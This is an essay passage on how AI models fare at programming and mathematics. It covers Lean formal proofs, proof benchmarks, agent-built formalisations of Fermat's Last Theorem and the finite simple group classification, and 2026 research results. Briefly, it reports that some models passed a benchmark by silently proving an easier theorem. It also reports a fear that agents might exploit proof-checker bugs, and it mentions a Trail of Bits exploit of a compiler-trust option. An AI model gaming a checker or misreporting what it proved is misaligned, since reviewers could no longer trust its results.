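| A program works if... | Who or what decides | Nearest counterpart in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| it gives the right result when the user runs it | the user | a correct numerical answer |
| it passes a set of tests | a program | a formula that holds in every case tried |
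| it withstands attack | an attacker | a claim that survives a search for counterexamples |
| a maintainer would merge it | an expert reader | a proof that a referee accepts |
| other people can change it years later | future developers | a proof whose ideas others can use |

In the first two rows, code can be good enough without understanding. This explains why the models of 2023 were already useful, since most people judged their programs by running them. Models did much worse in 2025 when their code had to withstand attackers or satisfy maintainers. Neither the database query nor the LOG_WARNING patch would have looked wrong to its user.

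A maintainer reviews a patch much as a referee reviews a proof. Both check whether the argument or design is sound and may send back work that is nearly right. Scores are lower in both fields when work is judged this way. In METR's study, about half of the patches that had passed the tests failed review, and GPT-5.4 did much worse on the full proofs in IMProofBench than on the short answers.

Code still has the advantage that people can use it before an expert has read it. A company can run an unreviewed program for a year and find out what is wrong with it, but mathematicians can't rely on an unchecked proof. When experts review both the code and the proofs, however, programming's lead over mathematics is hard to find. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 and proved seven of the ten lemmas in First Proof. Both tests use problems chosen to be difficult, so the two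 results don't measure which subject is easier, but they give no sign that models were still better at programming.

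## Formal proof, where data is scarce and checking is complete

Programming has both plentiful data and good checkers, so it is hard to tell which helped models more. Formal proof helps separate the two because it has a complete checker but little data. The Stack v2 is about 25,000 times as large as Mathlib, and a proof assistant rejects any proof with a wrong step, so the premises about data and errors both imply that models will fail. The arguments about feedback imply that they will succeed. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected the benefit of the checker to outweigh the lack of data and the strictness about errors. He called proof scripts one of the best uses of language models, because if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again.

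### A short proof in Lean

AlphaProof's exercise about odd numbers makes a convenient example. With Mathlib loaded, a Lean proof that two odd numbers have an even sum can look like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_odds (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m + 1
  rw [hk, hm]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They introduce two integers, `a` and `b`, and the assumptions `ha` and `hb`, which say that `a` and `b` are odd. The claim to prove is `Even (a + b)`, and `by` starts a list of tactics.

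Mathlib defines an odd number as one that equals 2k+1 for some integer k. The first `obtain` gets such a k from the assumption that a is odd and names the equation a = 2k+1 `hk`. The second does the same for b, using m. An even number is some integer added to itself, and the `use` line supplies k+m+1 as that integer. The goal is now a + b = (k+m+1) + (k+m+1). The `rw` line rewrites a and b as 2k+1 and 2m+1, and `ring` proves the resulting equation by routine algebra. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the theorem.

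Now suppose a model writes `use k + m` instead. Lean accepts that line, because any integer is a legal candidate, and the rewriting works as well. But `ring` can't prove the resulting equation, and Lean reports an unsolved goal that amounts to 2k + 2m + 2 = 2k + 2m. The message shows that the two sides differ by 2 without identifying the line that caused the difference. The mistake is easy to trace in a proof this short, but in a long one the model has to work backwards from the failure.

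### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of its informal counterpart. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who in the 1960s began work on Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer.

For the odd-number proof, the factor is about 1. The informal version ("Write a = 2k+1 and b = 2m+1. Then a+b = 2(k+m+1), which is even") has about as many characters as the five lines of tactics, because Mathlib supplies the definitions and `ring` does the algebra. Formal proofs are much longer than informal ones where a reader would rely on a picture or on experience. In one Putnam solution by Axiom, a company that builds automatic provers, a fact that is simple for a person took over 60 lines of Lean (Axiom, 2026).

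Asperti and colleagues estimate that a formal proof is usually 5 to 10 times as long as the printed one, but long proofs by AI can far exceed that. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports on a team based at Tsinghua University whose AI system turned 1,037 pages of group theory into 994,000 lines of formal proof, or about 960 lines per page. If a printed page holds 40 lines, the formal version is about 24 times as long, though some of the code must cover background that the original authors took for granted.

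Proofs about programs are long too. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the correctness proofs for CompCert, a C compiler written in the proof assistant Coq, have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

### From competition problems to graduate mathematics

In 2022, OpenAI's prover solved 36.6% of miniF2F. In 2026, *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues) described the best pass rates as close to saturation.

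*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, June 2026) compared 14 models on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, where each problem introduces definitions and lemmas that the proof has to use. Each model could make 32 attempts in each of two settings. In one, the attempts were independent. In the other, the model saw its last failed proof and Lean's error message before trying again.

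For independent attempts, the score for a smaller number k comes from a formula. If c of the 32 attempts succeeded, then k of them chosen at random include at least one success with probability

1 − C(32−c, k) / C(32, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that succeeded twice in 32 attempts would have a 6% chance with one attempt, 44% with eight and 100% with all 32.

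When given error messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the miniF2F problems and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 86% of the miniCTX problems. The messages raised Opus's miniCTX score by 22 points. Klingner and colleagues conclude that this feedback consistently beats independent attempts, but their results are more mixed. Across all the models, feedback raised the average score by 7.7 points on miniF2F and lowered it by 1.4 on miniCTX, where Gemini 3 Flash's score fell by 24. The researchers suspect that smaller models lose track of earlier errors when the messages are long. Each problem is worth two points, so small differences mean little.

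The models trained specifically for Lean did reasonably well on miniF2F, but on miniCTX, with independent attempts, they scored more than 20 points below the weakest general model. They were smaller than the leading general models, which may explain part of the gap, but their extra training on Lean did not make up for it.

Klingner and colleagues also sorted the failures. The four most common kinds were misused tactics, syntax errors, unsolved goals and failures to produce a real proof, which together made up 54.7% of all errors. The table shows how each of these, and two other kinds they discuss, could arise in the odd-number proof.

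| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misused tactic | Writing `rw [hk]` again when the goal no longer contains a |
| Syntax error | Leaving out a bracket in `⟨k, hk⟩` |
| Unsolved goal | Stopping before `ring` |
| No real proof | Writing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, instead of `ring` |
| Tactic after the end | Adding a second `ring` when nothing is left to prove |
| Invented lemma | Citing `Odd.plus_odd`, when Mathlib's name is `Odd.add_odd` |

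Opus used `sorry` unusually often, which Klingner and colleagues read as a willingness to admit defeat. In informal mathematics, models almost never reported being stuck. In Lean, `sorry` is the standard way to mark a gap, and a program can find every one without anyone reading the proof. The test also attached each model's proof to the original statement, so a model could not pass by proving an easier theorem without saying so, as some did in First Proof.

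Vals AI later worked with Lean experts to build a harder test, ProofBench. Epoch AI describes its problems as advanced undergraduate or graduate level. The leaderboard uses 100 private problems, and a model has up to 40 turns on each to search Mathlib and run code. A proof earns credit only if Lean accepts it.

The developers of Lean run a leaderboard of hard problems that they hoped would be mostly out of reach of public models at its launch. In an early snapshot, the best entry had solved 45 problems. In a later one, Axiom's prover had solved 264. The organisers add problems between releases, so the two totals may not refer to the same set. Gavin Zhao's *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (2026) gives a cleaner result on new problems. Axiom's system had proved eight of the twelve Putnam problems in Lean by the end of the competition, and it proved the other four in the following days.

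### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a year spent repairing a gap in his 1993 version. The proof is by contradiction. A solution would produce a certain curve, and Wiles's methods show that this curve must correspond to a special kind of function called a modular form. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, there would then have to be another modular form, of a kind that doesn't exist.

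Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in August 2026. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from the group of Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and the results each depends on, so agents can see what still needs a proof. The run produced 13 million lines of Lean, and the final theorem depends on about 29,500 other theorems.

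According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the run and wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng sometimes suggested priorities. The agents got much more from published work. They followed an exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and adapted 106 files from two human projects. One of these is Buzzard's at Imperial College London, which is funded until 2029. Its first phase aims to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. The agents' proof has about 100,000 lines for each of Wiles's 129 pages because they also had to formalise much of the mathematics he relied on, which Mathlib lacked.

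The agents made many mistakes. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and they caught several false ones. On the last morning, a false lemma passed one review, but another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, a reviewer realised that it had approved a different lemma after cancelling a function on the wrong side of an equation. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, but the agents could have wasted hours trying to write one.

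They also overestimated the difficulty of some steps. On the fifth morning, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem but finished it that night.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming the results it uses are true. The team therefore left the platform, recompiled everything, and built it as a single project that would fail if the proof had gaps or used any axioms beyond Lean's standard three. An outside tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement, and a separate reimplementation of Lean's core checker accepted every part.

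Buzzard told Anthropic that such proofs were now robust enough to build on. Claude's own assessment, two weeks after the run, was less favorable. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate text elsewhere in the project. An update to Lean and Mathlib forced changes in 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. The major theorems are also proved only in the special cases needed for Fermat's theorem, so other projects may not be able to use them. Software maintainers complain about the same kinds of faults, but Lean does not check for them.

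### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 other infinite families and 26 exceptions. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, although Scientific American noted in 2015 that some estimates were closer to 10,000 pages.

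In Han's article of 3 September 2026, a member of the Tsinghua team said that a complete formal version of the classification was still very far off. The team had spent months on four theorems along the route, including one on groups of odd order that had previously taken 15 people six years to formalise. Axiom announced a formal version of the complete classification on 26 October. Its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines, or roughly 2,900 for each of the 15,000 pages.

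People had a larger part here than in the Fermat project. Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof and directed them throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books. No single author had put all this material into one consistent account, and formalizing it exposed many errors. Most were misprints or missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious.

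The worst error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026) calls a key theorem in the classification in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49), according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). The theorem is still true, and Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a repair that uses a new theorem and builds on Solomon's work from 1976.

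### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Agents can use the same method on programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, such as damaged image files, to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the system converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed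 and prepared fixes for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these proofs. The proofs cover 239 particular tests and assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They also don't show that a library does its job correctly. For example, the leap-year program that gets 1900 wrong would pass because it never crashes.

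Almost everyone accepts "it must not crash" as a specification, and the existing tests already contained it, so the project avoided most of the decisions that Timbs thinks make software hard to verify. Someone has to write down any stronger guarantee. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the main code library for the Signal messaging protocol meets its security guarantees. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that describe those guarantees and the processor, which readers have to trust. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, but the agents that wrote the proofs worked without human guidance.

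Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification is now the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Signal figures support their claim.

### What a checker leaves open

In ordinary arithmetic, the statement "n − 5 + 5 ≥ 5 for every natural number n" is false when n is 3, because the left side is 3. Lean will accept a proof of it because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the left side is never less than 5. Zhai and colleagues warn that such mistakes seldom cause a compiler error, because the statement is still valid but no longer means what its author intended.

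The risk depends on how much a reader has to check. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only positive integers, addition and powers. Stating the classification theorem takes definitions of every group on the list, and a definition that accidentally let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove. Experts therefore have to read these definitions, even if nobody reads the proof.

Lean's users must also trust its kernel, the small core program that checks each proof. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains in an interview with Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), that only the kernel has to be right. Users should still take care, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows. The security company found that Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions disagreed about one operation on text, and used the contradiction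 to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on an option that trusts the compiler, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof showed this extra assumption.

A correct proof may also fail to explain why the theorem is true. Anthropic published the Fermat proof without comments, and according to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. On the sixth day, after a remark from a human reviewer, one of the agents had to reread the finished statements to work out which of Barry Mazur's arguments they had followed. Little is lost in this case, because readers can still turn to Wiles and to expositions of his work. Anthropic thinks a formal proof should not replace one written for people.

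### The premises after the autumn of 2026

Scarce data was a smaller obstacle than it looked. The Fermat run generated about six billion tokens, some 170 times the estimated size of Mathlib, and Lean could check all the proofs among them. But only text in Lean was scarce, since the models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and had access to the source papers. OpenAI's low score in 2022 also shows that a complete checker was not enough on its own.

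The evidence counts more strongly against the claim that a single error ruins a proof. Claude made errors throughout the run, but other agents or Lean caught them, and the finished 13 million lines contained no invalid step. Walter's error stayed in a human proof for 40 years, and the theorem still held. The part of the fourth premise that still holds is the difficulty of finding errors. Lean removes that difficulty for each proof step, but errors in choosing the statement to prove are still hard to find.

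Fermat's theorem and the classification are weak tests of the premise about standard requests, because the agents were following arguments that people had already found. Anthropic itself contrasts the Fermat project with the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Repairing the Unbalanced Group Theorem did require a new result, but the target was a known theorem and two experts helped.

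That February, Axiom (2026) had already given its prover an open conjecture by Fel about sets of whole numbers called numerical semigroups, along with a few formal definitions. The system found a proof and wrote it in Lean, with no published proof to translate and no hints from people after the start.

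## Research problems solved in 2026 and mathematicians' daily use

Few people outside its field had heard of Fel's conjecture, but between May and November 2026 models settled problems that nearly every mathematician knows, ending with the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, in August Aaron Pixton, who by then often used language models, estimated that they sped up his research by at most about 15%.

### The unit distance conjecture

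In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give 99 such pairs, while a 10-by-10 square grid with the same spacing gives 180.

A finer grid can have more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. A 100-by-100 grid of 10,000 points has 19,800 such pairs if the spacing is one unit. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, and also when they are three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². This raises the total to 56,248. Larger grids allow spacings where more combinations of steps give a distance of one unit, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, though extremely slowly.

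Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than a square grid. Under his conjecture, for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. Researchers believed for decades that variations on the square grid were the best possible, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Claims AI Solved One of Math's Most Famous Problems* (2026).

On 20 May 2026, five months after Hamkins complained of garbage answers, OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the conjecture without human help. RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) adds that Will Sawin of Princeton then refined the result. Because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows, the model needed an infinite family of arrangements and an argument that the count stays high throughout the family, so a reader can't check the disproof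 by counting the pairs in one picture. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the model's informal proof.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. This would mean that the original map never sends two different points to the same place.

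On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

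Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Verifying the counterexample requires showing that the determinant is constant and finding two points with the same image. A computer algebra program can do the first part at once, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes code for it. The geometric explanation in Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) also leads to a short calculation by hand, using the quantity r = y + 1/x, which is defined wherever x is not 0.

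1. Substituting r for y + 1/x and simplifying gives P = −Rr³ + r² + r/x and Q = −3Rr² + 4r + 2/x.

2. Replace (x, y, z) with (x, r, R). Here r changes one for one with y, and R changes by −x³ for each unit of z, so this step has determinant −x³.

3. Replace (x, r, R) with (P, Q, R). Since R stays the same, only the derivatives of P and Q with respect to x and r matter. The determinant is (−r/x²)(4 − 6Rr) + (2/x²)(−3Rr² + 2r + 1/x). Everything containing R or r cancels, which leaves 2/x³.

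4. The determinant of the whole map is the product, −x³ × 2/x³ = −2. The determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 wherever x is not 0, it equals −2 everywhere.

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Also, Q = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). The points (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4) also have this image, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false.

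The formulas in step 1 also explain why there are three such points. Eliminating x from them gives Rr³ − 2r² + Qr − 2P = 0, so undoing the map means solving a cubic equation for r, which usually has three solutions. Tao describes the map as a disguised multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic such as t(t − 1)(t − 2) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. Surprisingly, the pairs of factors Tao needs can be matched up with ordinary three-dimensional space, and he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

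Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find the map. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients had to be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have only 360 to adjust.

Lean proofs appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos and colleagues checked the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The conjecture is still open for two variables. Of all the famous results of 2026, this one most resembles programming, because a computer can reject a wrong guess in seconds and the model didn't need to explain its answer. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the model offered no explanation, and they account for which terms appear in the map but not for their coefficients.

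### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from the "trivial" ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

This controls how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is at most √x × ln x / (8π) for x above about 2,700. At one million, this limit is about 550.

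In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper, written by an unreleased version of Claude, that made progress on a related problem about primes. Claude had not proved the hypothesis itself, as Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November.

In his note on the proof, Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to attack the problem. He and Claude started from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. The method relies on repeated zeros. For example, if a polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, then the equation has at most ten solutions. Differentiation detects repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

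Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. To imitate repeated zeros, they considered chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for the sum that counts primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for the primes up to one million. Alpöge thinks this one line will astonish other mathematicians. His timeline starts on 6 October, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 16 November as its end.

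He published the 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be wrong to publish such an unreadable text.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers all four.

| Question | What the communities did |
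|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. One is con-leche, which Joachim Breitner had just finished. Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people feared an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

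On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil reported that several readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Buzzard's worry about long informal proofs evidently applies to proofs written by people as well, and by late 2026 models were helping readers find the errors.

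### Other results

The table lists other well-known problems from the second half of the year. An existence result shows that some object exists, and a universal result shows that something holds in every case.

| Date | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | The first non-sofic group, one that finite structures can't approximate in a certain sense | Existence |
| 1 August | Multicolour Ramsey numbers grow faster than exponentially | Existence |
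| 8 September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" in three dimensions | Existence |
| October | Landau–Siegel zeros, a possible kind of exception to a generalised Riemann hypothesis, don't exist | Universal |
| 20 November | Blow-up without any outside force on the fluid, for both the Euler and the Navier–Stokes equations | Existence |

According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the August results come from a set of ten by OpenAI, each on a problem open for at least a decade and each with a Lean proof. The Ramsey result extends a familiar puzzle, in which any group of six people must include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The number of people needed to guarantee a trio in which every pair has the same relationship grows as more kinds of relationship are allowed. OpenAI's model showed that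 this number grows faster than mathematicians had previously proved.

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and, for the Euler equations, Matei Coiculescu produced the November versions with heavy use of AI. Williams calls their Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's.

In October OpenAI also published hundreds of results at once, which mathematicians call "The Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results, while Torres cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377, most of them from a single prompt.

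### Gowers on counterexamples

On 12 August, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers noticed that models had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. He had in mind the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, the non-sofic group and the Ramsey numbers. This pattern might suggest that models are good at counterexamples and weak at proofs, since a model can keep guessing until it finds one object that works as a counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

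Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, finds it surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. He compares two theorems:

- Vinogradov: there is a number N such that, for every n from N upwards, there are three primes that add up to n.
- Gluskin: there is a constant c above 0 such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional spaces at a distance of at least cn from each other.

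Each space in Gluskin's result has a rule for measuring length, and the distance between two spaces measures how much distortion is needed to make one match the other. Vinogradov's and Gluskin's results have almost the same logical form, but mathematicians would call the first a theorem and the second an example. Gowers attributes this to the role of n. The difficulty in Vinogradov's result is making the primes add up to n, whereas in Gluskin's it is trivial to choose spaces of dimension n and hard to choose ones that are far apart.

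People call an object a counterexample when it refutes something they had good reason to expect. Few experts firmly believed that every group was sofic, so Gowers would call OpenAI's non-sofic group an example rather than a counterexample. He had once worked on the Ramsey problem and weakly expected the answer that OpenAI's model proved.

He also points out that nearly all research involves looking for something that exists. Someone proving a theorem by induction may need to find a stronger statement that makes the induction work, and someone linking two properties may need to find a third property between them. If models had a special talent for existence questions, they should be good at proofs too.

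Gowers's own explanation is that models have broad mathematical knowledge and work fast enough to try many unpromising ideas. These strengths help with some ways of finding examples, such as testing a stock of standard objects or picking one at random. They help less when a search branches into too many possibilities to try them all. In those cases, a mathematician needs a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often received a claimed reduction of his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without visible progress. He suspects that models may be slow to develop this sense because published proofs leave out the dead ends, though he doesn't rule out that they will develop it with further training.

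The autumn's results have made part of this analysis out of date. Gowers wrote that models' strongest theorems were mostly not at the level of their strongest counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis is a universal statement about infinitely many zeros, so no single object can prove it. He also reasoned, two months before The Drop, that if models were better than people at everything, there would be more of a flood of results.

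Gowers's explanation holds up better than his observation. A proof in Stepanov's style establishes a universal statement by constructing a suitable object, which is the kind of overlap he described. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also draws on an enormous range of existing mathematics, which suits a model that knows most of it. It is harder to say whether Claude could recognize the right approach, because Alpöge chose the starting point and the direction, though the √X proposal was Claude's. In August, Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was new to him and led to much further work. Nobody can apply that test to the Riemann proof until people understand it.

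### Successes without a denominator

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often models succeed. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He said models were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. If OpenAI's 377 results came from 1,000 attempts, its models solved more than a third of what they tried, but if they came from 100,000, the models solved fewer than one in 250. Torres also notes that, by mid-November, nobody had run Buzzard's last two tests on many of these results.

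The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Such selection is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a test long before any model could attempt it. A week before the proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035. Still, the proof was one success by an expert working closely with an unreleased model, so it is weak evidence of how a typical mathematician would fare with a typical problem.

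First Proof's fixed problem sets are less prone to selection bias because the organisers also reported the failures. But the lemmas in them already had human proofs, unlike new research questions.

### Pixton's notes of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and again a year later, Pixton described how useful models were for his own research. The table compares the two accounts.

| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
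|---|---|---|
| Writing code to explore examples | Helpful | Helpful, and now takes only a description in ordinary language |
| Finding relevant papers | Helpful | Helpful, as a starting point |
| Explaining mathematics | Unhelpful | Poor |
| Checking a statement for something simple he has missed | Not listed as a use | Good |
| Proving things | Unhelpful | Not particularly useful so far |

In 2025 Pixton thought the pattern came from how easily he could verify the output. He could run code on examples he had already worked out by hand, but had to check a proof line by line. The doubtful steps in a person's proof are usually few and easy to spot, but any line of a model's proof could be wrong. One model split an argument into odd and even n, then wrote in the even case "Since n/2 is odd", which is false when n is divisible by 4.

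By 2026 Pixton knew of many impressive solutions by models, and the unit distance result was among his favourites. But he thought their success rate was quite low on problems that there is reason to believe are hard. He once asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. Its proof had four main steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed, and the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or wrong justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then found a better argument himself. He thinks he would have done better to take the observation and ignore the rest.

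Many of his questions also have a form that models handle badly. He is more likely to want "a good formula for X" than to ask whether a given statement is true. Lean can confirm that a formula is correct, but somebody has to judge whether it is good. The same difficulty arose with an IMProofBench problem, where a model gave a correct sum instead of the closed formula the problem's author wanted.

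Pixton's estimate of 15% follows partly from how he spends his time. If coding and literature searches took up an eighth of a mathematician's week and a model did them instantly, the mathematician would finish the week's work in seven-eighths of the time, a speed-up of about 14%. Pixton says the main bottleneck is his own understanding, which depends mostly on how long he has thought about the mathematics or discussed it with colleagues.

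This is one person's impression, and he warns that others will have different experiences. Such self-assessments can also be badly wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Gowers had a much better experience in May 2026. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) reports that he used GPT-5.5 Pro to obtain, in under two hours, a result he judged to be at the level of a reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD. The difference may be partly due to the area of mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, told Physics World that AI seems to do "a lot better at certain types of maths than others".

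### Understanding in the prover and in the reader

The third premise is that a prover has to understand a proof, since a proof consists of reasons. This is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof, because no person understood the whole argument when the Lean communities certified it. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of one of the theories the proof uses, and that he is roughly paraphrasing a machine-written summary for the parts where Claude is the expert.

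Claude may have understood the argument, since it proposed steps that worked and nobody had written the argument before. But Gowers warns that an idea that looks like deep thought may be modelled on an argument already in the literature. The 250,000-page version also gives reason for doubt. Alpöge looked up its first theorem, which began by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Lean's result doesn't depend on whether Claude understood the argument, because the kernel checks each step in the same way whoever wrote it.

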